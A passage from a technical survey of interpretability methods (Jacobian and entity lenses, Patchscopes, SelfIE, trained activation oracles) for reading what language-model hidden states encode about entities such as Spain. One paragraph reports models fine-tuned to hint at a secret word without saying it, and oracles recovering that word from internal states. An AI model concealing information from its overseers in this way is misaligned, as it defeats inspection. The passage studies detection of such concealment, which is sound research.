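This leaves one square matrix per layer, which they compute once and apply to any state from that layer:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

A derivative from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word and the effects of that particular prompt. The prompt-specific effects should average out over many passages. Including later positions helps with facts such as "euro", which may come up a few words after "Spain". In an LRE, the constant term carries the relation. The lens has no constant term, so "Madrid" and "euro" again appear in one list, with no labels for their relations to Spain.

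If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The two can differ when a layer stores its content in different coordinates from the final layer. Suppose an intermediate layer of the toy model stores the same content about Spain with the two numbers swapped, as (1, 2), and the later layers only swap them back. The derivative of a swap is the matrix that performs the swap, so the Jacobian lens turns (1, 2) into (2, 1) before applying the unembedding matrix.

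| Token | Row of W_U | Logit lens on (1, 2) | Jacobian lens, after the swap to (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| euro | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| the | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| yen | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The logit lens gives "euro", while the Jacobian lens gives "Madrid", which is what the model would go on to produce. The logit lens's error would be easy to miss because the euro is Spain's currency. The error is clear for Japan, whose state with the numbers swapped is (1, −2), because the logit lens ranks "Madrid" first. A plausible top word is therefore not enough to show that a lens is reading the state in the right coordinates.

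### How good the approximation is

In a real model, the derivative differs from state to state, and J(ℓ) is only an average. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out what this average approximates. Let y be the average of the present and future final states that follow from a state h. The linear map that best predicts y from h, in the sense of the smallest squared error, has the slope

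W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

If the hidden states follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian equals W* exactly; otherwise, the two differ. In either case, a linear map cannot reproduce the curvature of the real function. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest for early layers and shrank towards the output.

In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the lens's output is mostly noise. The Anthropic researchers say they don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or contain something the lens fails to read. Yan and colleagues' result favours the second explanation, though a large approximation error doesn't prove that there was anything to read. The LREs that work from layer 3 of GPT-J also favour it, but they come from a different model and use a map made for one relation.

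One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that the model itself also changes at about this depth. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country's name, and replaced the name's embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the state at the name reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way up, it was close to one country or the other. They measured this without the lens. The result is about which country the state represents, not when facts about the country become available.

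Yan and colleagues also measured each pair of positions' contribution to the average by the squared size of its Jacobian, and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself, especially in later layers, and others involved a few positions that influence, or depend on, many others. Building the lens from only the top 10% to 20% of positions improved its readings of intermediate concepts. The average therefore leans towards the next word or so, even though it formally covers everything the model might say later. At "Spain", the upper layers may again give "is" or "and" instead of facts about the country.

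The Jacobian lens has worked better in some models than in others. Anthropic developed it on its own Claude models, where it recovered unspoken intermediate steps more reliably than the logit and tuned lenses. An independent replication on the two smallest GPT-2 models found no advantage. In the smaller model, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. In the larger, it virtually tied with the logit lens at one of the 23 layers and did worse at the rest. It was also worse at predicting words up to five positions further ahead, and fitting it on more text didn't help.

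The result for the next token doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports that the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three lenses at that task. The result for later words is harder to explain, since the lens is designed to take later words into account. Neither test looked for concepts that the model uses without saying them, which are more like facts in an entity state. The logit lens also works unusually well in GPT-2, which leaves the Jacobian lens less to correct. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial, reports a small positive result on an open model, Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. On the prompt "the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens gave "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens gave "spider" only after layer 26. This was a single prompt, and the tutorial's author already knew its intermediate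 step.

### Names of more than one token

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can only return single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", a model should first identify the object as a black hole. The lens ranked "black" eighth in Llama-3.1-8B, but that token could equally be part of another phrase, such as "black coffee".

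Their extension, *Concept Lens*, treats such tokens as possible beginnings of names. The model completes each token into candidates, with the original prompt as context. The researchers then put each candidate into a fixed, unrelated text, derive a vector for it from the states that follow, and compare this vector with the state they want to read. With the Jacobian lens, this method ranked the right concept in the top ten 36.6% of the time across five models and 2,400 prompts. The main obstacle was finding the right candidate. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the list themselves, success rose to 80–99%, depending on the model and the lens.

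The candidate search is limited as a way to learn what a state contains, because much of the name could come from the prompt instead. Given the original prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the name correctly 89.9% of the time. Comparing each candidate with the state is a useful check, because the score ignores the probability the model assigned to the candidate.

### The entity lens

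General text contains few statements about countries, so an average over it may be a poor guide to what the model would say about Spain. Rohweder and colleagues narrow the average to entities of one type. They put reference entities into the prompt "{} is known for" and differentiate the final state at the end of the prompt with respect to the entity state. If reference entity i has state sᵢ and Jacobian Jᵢ, they read an entity e in one of two ways before applying the unembedding matrix:

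noncontrastive entity lens: meanᵢ [ Jᵢ sₑ ]

contrastive entity lens: meanᵢ [ Jᵢ (sₑ − sᵢ) ]

The contrastive version removes what the entity shares with the reference entities. For "Russia", with Spain and Italy as references, it is meant to promote "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe". It can also remove the answer when the reference entities share it. Rohweder and colleagues read the states of 61 French speakers, whose native language the model gives as French. With eight non-French people as references, the median rank of "French" was 47. With eight French people, it fell to 665, while the noncontrastive lens still ranked it 55th. Similarly, a contrastive reading of "Spain" against Italy and France would tend to cancel "euro".

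Both versions help to predict where LREs work, although neither uses a relation or any attributes. Rohweder and colleagues tested this on the 28 relations from Hernandez and colleagues' collection that have named entities as subjects. For each relation, they found the rank of the model's own top answer for every subject in the lens's output, and used the median of the log ranks as the relation's score. They then compared these scores with the relations' LRE faithfulness. In OLMo-3-7B, the rank correlation was 0.7355 for the contrastive lens, where 1 would mean that both measures put the relations in the same order. They take this as evidence that linear decodability depends largely on what the entity state already makes available, and less on the relation.

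Several simpler explanations don't account for the correlation. It rose slightly, to 0.757, after controlling for the number of subjects per answer, which matters because relations with few possible answers are easier to get right. Controlling for how common the answer tokens are gave 0.755. Leaving out each type of subject in turn gave correlations between 0.696 and 0.799. How often the attributes appeared in OLMo's training data also predicted faithfulness, but less strongly, with a correlation of 0.571.

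With only 28 data points, though, a small error can change the correlation a lot. The tokeniser splits off the space before a year, so at first the LREs for presidents' birth and election years scored 100% for predicting a space. Without correcting these two relations, the correlation would have been 0.416.

The results for the other models are more mixed. The table gives the correlation with LRE faithfulness for each readout, including the attributes rate from the previous section.

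| Model | Contrastive entity lens | Noncontrastive entity lens | Logit lens | Attributes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 | −0.40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 | −0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.656 | 0.671 | 0.658 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 | 0.00 |

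The entity lens has a positive correlation in every model, but the plain logit lens does better in GPT-J and clearly better in Qwen3 8B Base, and in Mistral it falls between the two versions. The prediction therefore does not always depend on the derivatives. The prompt's wording also matters. In Qwen3 8B Base, "{} is known for" originally gave a correlation of only 0.34. Rohweder and colleagues noticed that states at the first position of a text were abnormally large in this model. After seeing the low result, they added a line break before the name, which raised the correlation to 0.66. They use the line break in four of the seven models. The attributes rate has no useful positive correlation in any model, so a state can be full of words related to an entity without making a particular relation easy to decode.

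### Facts the model knows but doesn't bring up

Rohweder and colleagues also recorded how often the correct attribute was among the entity lens's top five words. To see whether this reflects *salience*, meaning how readily the entity evokes the attribute, they had OLMo-3-7B write freely about each entity from two neutral openings and checked whether the text mentioned the attribute.

| Relation | Attribute comes up in free text | Attribute in the lens's top five | Median rank of the model's answer | LRE faithfulness |
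|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and its country | 96% | 71% | 3 | 89% |
| Athlete and sport | 69% | 36% | 17 | 95% |
| Country and capital | 29% | 42% | 7 | 88% |
| Country and currency | 20% | 3% | about 31,000 | 40% |
| Person and father | 11% | 1% | about 5,100 | 7% |

Across 14 relations, the correlation between the first two columns was 0.57. Text that a model generates about a city almost always mentions the country, but text about a country seldom mentions the currency. The prompt used for the lens makes this worse, since few countries are known for their currency.

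The top-five rates cover every fact in the dataset, including facts the model may not have learned, which could explain some of the misses. This is unlikely to be the explanation for currencies, because GPT-J, a much older model, gets most of them right when prompted, while the top-five rate of 3% is only one country out of 30. Gaps in what the model learned probably matter more for fathers. When prompted, GPT-J gives the correct father only about a fifth of the time, and LLaMA-13B, also an older model, about two thirds of the time, but both are far above the top-five rate of 1%.

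The currency LRE is further evidence that the lens misses available information. It reproduced the model's answer for 40% of countries, although the entity lens typically ranked that answer around 31,000th. The difference came from asking about currency. The 40% is probably somewhat inflated, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β on the same countries they scored. With the layer fixed halfway up the model and β = 3, the LRE found the right currency for only one country in ten.

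A known fact can be missing from the lens's output because of low salience, but in other cases the state seems to represent a different entity with a similar name. OLMo-3-7B writes the correct constellation for 48% of stars, but the entity lens ranks it in the top five for only 6%. Many stars have names like "rho01 Cnc", for which the lens gives "machining" and "CNC", words associated with computer-controlled machine tools. For the actor Barry Sobel, it gives "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel.

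These problems limit what the lens can show about a single fact. Within a relation, the correlation between a fact's rank in the entity lens and its rank in the LRE had a median of only 0.235, and it was negative for people and their universities. Many of the university names begin with "University", so a method that scores only the first token can count an answer as correct without identifying the university.

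## Patching the entity state into an inspection prompt

In *patching*, a researcher copies the entity state from one run of a model into a second run on a different text, the *inspection prompt*, which is worded so that the model will continue with an attribute or a description. The model's own later layers process the state, whereas the linear readouts replace those layers with a matrix. The output is generated text, so it can be a name of several tokens or a whole sentence. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) provides a general framework for patching, in which each particular set-up is called a Patchscope.

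### The steps and the choices

Suppose a researcher wants to read the state at "Spain" in "Spain borders Portugal". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the inspected model on this text, the source prompt, and keep the state h(ℓ, i) at position i, the last token of the name, after layer ℓ.
2. Apply a mapping f to the state, or leave it unchanged.
3. Run the decoding model on an inspection prompt, such as "The currency of x", up to layer ℓ*.
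4. Overwrite the state at position i*, here the position of "x", then run the remaining layers and generate text as usual.

In symbols, the overwriting step is

h*(ℓ*, i*) ← f(h(ℓ, i))

The source prompt, position, model and layer determine which state the researcher reads. To decode that state, the researcher chooses the inspection prompt, the position i*, the mapping f, the decoding model and the layer ℓ*. In the simplest case, the decoding model is the inspected model and f leaves the state unchanged.

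Inserting the unchanged state at the last layer gives the logit lens. No layers remain to attend to the inspection prompt, so its wording makes no difference, and the model only multiplies the state by its unembedding matrix. At the same layer, using the tuned lens's affine map as f gives the tuned lens, and using an LRE gives the attribute lens. When ℓ* is lower, the model's own layers process the state. They can do things that a linear map can't, but they can also add facts that were not in the state.

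### Three inspection prompts

A *token identity* prompt repeats a few arbitrary tokens, as in "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", and the hidden state is patched in at the question mark. The pattern encourages the model to write out whatever the state represents. In the researchers' illustration, the state at "CEO" in "Amazon's former CEO attended Oscars" gives "Jeff Bezos". They tested the prompt on a different task, recovering the model's next-token prediction from an intermediate state. From layer 10 upwards, the prompt did better in four models than both the logit lens and a version of the tuned lens fitted by linear regression. In the first ten layers, it did about as well as the logit lens.

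An *attribute* prompt states a relation and ends with a placeholder, as in "The largest city in x". *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), an interactive article about the method, uses Spain as its example, so the output should contain "Madrid". Attribute prompts need no training data or fixed list of answers, and they did at least as well as a trained probe on most of the relations that Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested.

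A *description* prompt lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder, where the entity's hidden state is inserted. The researchers used "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", then a similar entry for Samsung, then "x" as the placeholder. The model continues with a description of whatever entity it decodes at "x".

The same state can produce very different text under different prompts. In one demonstration, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took a state from layer 3 at "Cape Town" in Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, and inserted it at the bottom of the same model. The model continued "Tell me a story about" with a story about a girl named Nandi in a city called Cape Town, and "Generally, the weather in" with a description of mild winters and warm summers. When asked for the latitude and longitude, it correctly named South Africa as the country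 but gave coordinates nearly 600 kilometres too far north. The state evidently identified Cape Town in all three cases, but it surely did not contain Nandi and may not have contained the wrong latitude.

### Following a name through the first ten layers

Vocabulary projection produces little readable output in the early layers, where the model resolves a name to an entity. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the description prompt to study this stage. They took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities from PopQA, a dataset of questions about entities, and ran Vicuna 13B on each name alone. They took the hidden state at the name's last token from each of the first ten layers and inserted it into the description prompt at the same layer. They scored the output against the entity's short Wikipedia description using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts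 share in the same order.

The overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. It was much lower for rare entities than for popular ones. Two other measures, including one that compares meanings instead of words, showed the same trends. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the descriptions changed as follows:

| Layer | Description, shortened | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country within the UK | Wales |
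| 3 | Country in Europe | Wales, more vaguely |
| 4 | Title of female sovereigns or queens consort | Princess of Wales, loosely |
| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales | Princess of Wales, nobody in particular |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales (1961–1997), first wife of Prince Charles | Diana |

The state seems to take in the name from right to left, starting with the last token. Other names show the same pattern. For "Paris Hilton", whose last token is apparently "ton", the output described a type of pasta at the first layer, Hilton Hotels at the second, and the socialite at layer 5. In Pythia 12B, another open model, the output for "Alexander the Great" first described Great Britain, then the financial crash of 1929, and then, at layer 5, an ancient Greek ruler. This fits Geva and colleagues' reason for reading at the last token.

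In the Diana table, each state was inserted at the layer it came from, so the insertion layer changed along with the state, and either could have changed the description. Hussein and colleagues avoid this by always inserting at the first layer of a 40-layer model, so any difference between descriptions must come from the state. They had another language model rate how well each description matched Wikipedia, and found that the 40-layer model typically settled on the right entity in the first half of its layers.

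The scores for rare entities are harder to interpret. A low score could mean that the model never learned much about the entity, that the state didn't identify it, or that the readout failed. Overlap is also a loose measure of whether a description is right, because "American actor" matches part of the Wikipedia entry for many people.

### Where did Diana's dates come from?

The layer-6 description gives the correct years of Diana's birth and death. The state may have contained those years, which would mean the model had already recalled them after six of its 40 layers, but there are at least two other explanations.

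The remaining 34 layers may have supplied the dates. The first row of the table shows that the second run can contribute facts. The state at "Wales" has had almost no processing after a single layer, so inserting it is close to typing the word, yet the model correctly describes a country in the United Kingdom. Similarly, a state at layer 6 that only identified Diana could have led the model to give her dates.

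The model may also have drawn the dates from its own output. It had already written "Diana, Princess of Wales" before it wrote "1961", and it processes its own output from the bottom layer up, like any other text. After writing the name, it could probably have produced the dates without the inserted state, so they are very weak evidence about what the state contained.

The name "Diana" is better evidence because it came first and doesn't appear in the inspection prompt. But she is such a famous holder of the title that the model might have produced her name from a state meaning only "Princess of Wales". "Dwayne Johnson" is stronger evidence. From layer 3, the model described an American actor and professional wrestler, which would be a strange guess from "Johnson" alone. At layers 1 and 2, it had described the company Johnson & Johnson.

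Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after patching can add information, so the method doesn't guarantee that the state itself stores everything in the output. But moving the state to a new prompt does guarantee that nothing else from the source text can get in. They conclude that a Patchscope shows whether information can be decoded from the state with the help of the computation that follows. For "Spain" and "euro", this supports only the weaker claim that the state and the model's layers are together enough to produce the attribute. Controls that give the model only text are needed to determine how much of that requires more than the name.

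An attribute prompt avoids part of the problem if the answer comes immediately, since the model then cannot write the entity's name first. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues accept an answer anywhere in the first 20 tokens. In one of their examples, they read the state at the name of Thurman Munson, a baseball player, with the prompt "In their sport, the position played by x". The output began with "the Yankees' catcher". "Catcher" is correct, but the model had already written the name of Munson's team, from which it could infer at least the sport.

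### SelfIE and a score for each word

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a similar method, *SelfIE*, at about the same time for chat models, mainly the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat. Their prompt presents the state as a message from the user, with five placeholders in the user's turn, and the model's reply begins with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They replace all five placeholders with the same state at layer 3, whichever layer it came from. Patchscopes allows this setup too, but the description study used a single placeholder and inserted the state at the layer it came from.

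Using one fixed layer assumes that layer 3 can usefully process a state from, say, layer 40. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that each layer adds to a shared stream, much as nostalgebraist did for the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues measured differences between layers that are evidence against a strong form of this assumption.

Chen and colleagues also noticed that the model tends to keep writing after it has described the state. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the state may have contained the whole statement or only the mountain. They therefore give each word a *relevancy score*, the difference that the inserted state makes to its probability:

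relevancy(tᵢ) = P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier output, inserted state) − P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier output)

For Diana, the relevancy score would help to show how much the name and the dates each depend on the patched state. Suppose that, once her name is in the output, the model gives "1961" a probability of 0.90 with the state in place and 0.85 without it. The year's relevancy is then only 0.05, so the model must be getting it mostly from the text already written. "Diana" would be very unlikely without the state, so its score would be high.

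The score can't distinguish facts already in the state from facts that the remaining layers add. A state from layer 1 at "Wales" would greatly raise the probability of "United Kingdom", although almost all the recall would happen in the second run. A high score means that the state caused the model to write the word, but the state may identify only the entity.

One of Chen and colleagues' experiments largely avoids this problem. They used TextWorld, a generator of text-based games, to produce descriptions of objects and actions in an invented setting. They then inserted the hidden state from the last mention of an object into an inspection prompt and asked the model to choose between two possible conditions of that object. The model was right in roughly 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. This accuracy was comparable to that of a linear probe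 trained on 100 examples. Because the model couldn't know the answers from general knowledge, the information had to come through the inserted state. But the game's text had supplied that information, so the result is little evidence of how much stored knowledge an entity state holds.

The same experiment shows that a readout can fail for reasons unrelated to the state. Smaller versions of the model were less accurate, but they also gave more responses that were neither of the two options. These made up 27% of responses from the 7-billion-parameter version and 18% from the 13-billion-parameter version, compared with 4% from the largest. When Chen and colleagues counted only responses that followed the instruction, all three sizes did about equally well.

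A stronger decoding model can also improve the descriptions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted affine maps between the layers of Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B, and used them to insert states from the smaller model into the larger one. The resulting descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia than those the smaller model produced from its own states. The larger model may have decoded the states better, or it may have supplied more facts of its own after identifying the entities. The overlap score can't distinguish between these explanations.

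### Layers and the leftover placeholder

With the attribute prompt, patching works best when the source and insertion layers are both early or middle layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had less success with states from late layers, which they attribute to the model's shift towards predicting the next word. Inserting at late layers also worked less well. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, accuracy was also generally higher when they inserted below layer 20. They suggest that information inserted later can't reach the position where the model writes its answer.

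Hussein and colleagues advise starting by inserting the state at the same layer it was taken from, and moving to a lower layer for a fuller description. This helps produce readable output, but a lower insertion leaves more layers that can add to the state, which makes it harder to tell what the state originally contained. Success rates also depend on how the insertion layer is chosen. In the attribute test on GPT-J, Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted a state as correctly read if any insertion layer produced the answer. That gives every state 28 attempts, one per layer, so a researcher who chose one layer in advance should expect a lower success rate.

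The placeholder causes part of the trouble with late insertion. If the researcher overwrites "x" at layer 7, its original states remain in the layers below. They can't affect the first new token, because the position of "x" has the inserted state from layer 7 upwards. But when the model processes that token to predict the next one, its lower layers attend to the original states of "x". With the state for "Paris Hilton" inserted at layer 5 or 6, Vicuna 13B described a socialite. With insertion at layer 7 it gave "Placeholder for a variable or concept", and at layer 10 "x is a placeholder".

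Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this *placeholder contamination* and suggest that it may explain why overlap with Wikipedia falls after layer 5, so the fall is not good evidence that the state loses information about the entity. Models may also differ in how susceptible they are to it. In the published examples from Pythia 12B, George Washington and the *Titanic* were still recognisable at layer 10.

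### The wording of the prompt

The clearest evidence that the prompt's wording matters comes from *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which uses a method closely related to Patchscopes to test how much one hidden state reveals about text several tokens ahead. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J writes "New York City". Pal, Sun and colleagues took the state at "in" and inserted it, at the same layer, into the last token of a generic prompt such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". If the model then writes "New York City", the state must have carried information about more than the next word.

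They compared four prompts of this kind with a *soft prompt*, ten vectors used in place of words. They trained a separate soft prompt for each layer so that the model's predictions after the insertion would match its original ones. The table gives the accuracy at layer 14 for the second token ahead ("York" in the example), broken down by the length of the token the state came from.

| State taken from | Fixed prompt | Soft prompt |
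|---|---|---|
| Token under four characters | 22% | 47% |
| Token of four or more characters | 18% | 52% |

The model already had "New" in its context when it predicted "York", so some of these correct predictions didn't require the state. Pal and colleagues' baseline, which uses only counts of word pairs, was right 20% of the time, and the fixed prompts did about as well. The soft prompt shows that the states do contain information about later words, which the fixed prompts mostly failed to extract. Its accuracy on later words was highest for states from the middle layers, whereas accuracy on the immediate next token peaked at the last layer.

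Future Lens can also reveal facts about an entity, although Pal and colleagues didn't design it for that. In "Marty McFly from", middle-layer states at "Fly", the last token of the name, produced "movie Marty McFly". Several late-layer states at "from" produced the film's title, *Back to the Future*.

The examples in an inspection prompt might also supply the content of the answer, not just its form. "Country in Europe", the layer-3 description for Diana, closely resembles the prompt's own description of Syria, "Country in the Middle East". Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, checked for this while using patching to read soft prompts trained for tasks such as sorting news articles. They averaged their results over three inspection prompts with different examples, and also tried an empty prompt and a line of "Lorem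 ipsum" filler. The empty and filler prompts still produced relevant labels for the tasks, though in a much less consistent format, so the labels in their setting came from the inserted vectors. A similar check would be easy to run on entity states.

### The size of the inserted vector

The length of the vector also affects the output. States usually grow longer with depth, so a state from a late layer may be far longer than anything an early layer normally receives. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) tested this with directions that a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, had extracted from a model's hidden states. They inserted each direction at many lengths and asked the model what the word meant. The model gave contradictory explanations when the vector was short, and empty phrases about a word "used to refer to something specific" when it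 was long. The best length varied between directions.

The failures are hard to spot because the text stays fluent. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction that responds to code for handling events. When the direction was scaled to three different lengths, the model described a small hill, an alarm and a formal meeting. To deal with this, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* runs a Patchscope at several lengths and has another model choose the most coherent list of words. This removes obvious noise, but a coherent list can still be wrong, just as the fluent description of a small hill was.

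Pepper and colleagues also measured how often the method works without training. For Llama-3.1-8B, they made vectors from prompts about Wikipedia topics, inserted each vector at six different lengths, and looked for the topic whose stored description was closest to the model's output. The closest topic was the right one 1.3% of the time, and the right topic was among the closest hundred 17.2% of the time. These vectors were differences between states at the end of a prompt, so the figures may not carry over to entity states.

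In a second test, closer to reading entities, Pepper and colleagues used questions that the model answers correctly through an unmentioned entity, such as Plato in a question about the birthplace of the author of *The Republic*. They generated ten descriptions from the state at every layer and token. For 56% of the 500 questions, at least one description named the right entity. But a question of 15 tokens would yield 4,800 descriptions from the model's 32 layers, and even where the method succeeded, only about 0.4% of the descriptions contained the name. Someone who didn't already know the entity would have little reason to pick it out.

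## Training a model to describe hidden states in words

A patched model has to make sense of a kind of vector that it never received at that position during its training. This may be why the untrained descriptions in Pepper and colleagues' topic test so seldom pointed to the right topic. Since 2024, several groups have trained models for the task. They collect hidden states, pair each one with a text that describes it or answers a question about it, and insert the state into a prompt as in patching. They then adjust some of the weights to make the paired text more probable. If v is the inserted state, q is the wording of the prompt, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the text, training minimises

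L = −(1/T) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | v, q, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

The training loss is the ordinary one for a language model, with a vector added to the input. The methods differ in which weights the researchers train and where the texts come from, and both choices affect how to interpret an answer such as "euro". A decoding model could learn facts from the training texts, as a probe can from its labels, and also keeps most of the facts it knew before.

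### A small adapter and a frozen model

The lightest approach leaves the model's own weights alone. Pepper and colleagues train only an *adapter*, a function that transforms the state before it takes the place of the placeholder's embedding. It plays the role of the mapping f in Patchscopes. Their simplest effective version is

f(h) = αh + b

where α is a single number and b is a vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, that makes 4,097 numbers to train.

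They had two sources of vectors with descriptions. One was sparse autoencoders, which had already supplied tens of thousands of directions with machine-written labels. The other was Wikipedia vectors like those in their topic test, taken from nearly 50,000 prompts that began "Tell me about". They paired each Wikipedia vector with 15 to 20 descriptions of its topic. On topics left out of training, the model's description came closest to the right topic 79.4% of the time, up from 1.3% before training. Replacing α with a full matrix raised this to 93.7%.

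The simple adapter is too small to store much about any topic, so the states must already have held enough information to identify the topic, which the untrained method failed to extract. Much of the gain seems to come from b, which accounted for about 85% of the improvement in loss on the autoencoder directions. Since b is the same for every input, it carries no information about any particular one. It probably helps by making the model write a label at all.

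These scores are for naming topics, not for stating facts about them. The model could still add facts after recognising the topic, as it may have done with Diana's dates. Adapters are also sensitive to the kind of vector. When Pepper and colleagues trained the simple adapter on autoencoder directions, it found the right Wikipedia topic less than 9% of the time. Neither training set contains states taken at a name in running text, although Pepper and colleagues report that adapters recovered entities that a model uses without naming in two-step questions.

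### Answering questions about a state

A researcher who wants one particular fact from a state needs a decoding model that accepts questions. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this task in 2024 and called it *LatentQA*. They fine-tuned a language model on conversations in which an instruction gives the assistant a trait or a constraint, such as acting like a pirate. The decoding model receives states from the instruction, the user's message, or the message and the reply together. A typical question is "What is the assistant's tone?", with an answer such as "Formal and professional". The questions concern how an assistant behaves, so any skill at reading facts about Spain would have to carry over from training on behavior.

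Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training to produce a general question-answerer, which they call an *activation oracle*. Each prompt names the layer, gives one placeholder for each inserted state, and ends with a question. LatentQA overwrites the placeholder's state hᵢ, but Karvonen and colleagues add the inspected state vᵢ to it after the second layer, rescaled to the same length:

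hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

The rescaling spares the researcher the search for a workable length, which made untrained patching so fragile.

They trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. The first is the LatentQA data. The second is yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, made from seven existing classification datasets. In the third, the oracle receives states from up to 20 consecutive tokens of ordinary text and has to write up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. This task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like. But it rewards the oracle for reconstructing the text, which could encourage it to answer from the name alone.

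The oracles can do more than reconstruct text. In one test, 20 fine-tuned models had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internal states. The prompts did not reveal the word, and the oracle had trained only on states from the original model, so the information had to come through the inserted states. Karvonen and colleagues also report that oracles recovered biographical facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning.

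In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) revised the recipe because the oracles often gave vague answers or invented details. They blame part of this on the LatentQA data, whose answers are often hard to recover from the hidden states, so training may reward guessing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reproduce an item that shows the vagueness. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the expected answer is that it presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry".

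Replacing this data was the most effective of Bauer and colleagues' four changes, raising the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where chance is zero. To make the new data, another language model split a piece of the inspected model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be one that could not be answered from the text of the first part but might be answered from the hidden states for that part. Switching the token-prediction task to text that the inspected model had written itself raised the score from 0.244 to 0.274. Reading from about 62% of the way up the model instead of the middle also helped, and feeding in five neighbouring layers at once helped more. Doubling the strength of the inserted states made little difference overall, but improved the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. All four changes together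 raised the benchmark score to 0.435.

None of this work targets facts about entities, but some of the practical findings carry over. On one set of open-ended questions, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last state and 2.10 when it received the last 50. An entity state is a single vector, so it is probably a hard case. Bauer and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each secret-word question and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases but raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%. Agreement is weaker evidence for well-known facts, because an oracle that has recognised Spain could answer "euro" all ten times even if the state contains nothing about the currency.

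An oracle can also use the question to guess the answer. If it can detect only that a state belongs to a European country, "euro" is a good guess for the country's currency. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same objection to asking an oracle whether a model has inferred that its user is Russian. Simple rewordings of a question also raised or lowered their own oracles' scores by about ten percentage points.

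### Does a model read its own states best?

In most of this work, the decoding model starts as a copy of the inspected model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether that matters by fine-tuning several models to describe directions in the states of one model, Llama-3.1-8B. A direction that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for instance, should get the description "city names". The training descriptions came from an automatic procedure that chooses

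E* = argmax_E mean corr(a, â_E)

Here a is how strongly each token's state in a text points along the direction, and â_E is the strength that another model predicts from description E. The explainer receives the direction in place of an embedding and learns to write E*, using the cross-entropy loss given above. If its states have a different number of dimensions from those of the inspected model, a matrix trained at the same time converts the direction.

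Li, Guo and colleagues then tried the explainers on new directions, on whole hidden states, and on differences between the states of paired factual prompts, such as one about Paris and one about Rome. The table's first column gives a language model's rating of how well each description matches the existing label. The other columns give the correlation between predicted and actual strength. All scores are out of 100.

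| Decoding model | New directions | Whole states | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the inspected model | 76.0 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random starting matrix | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
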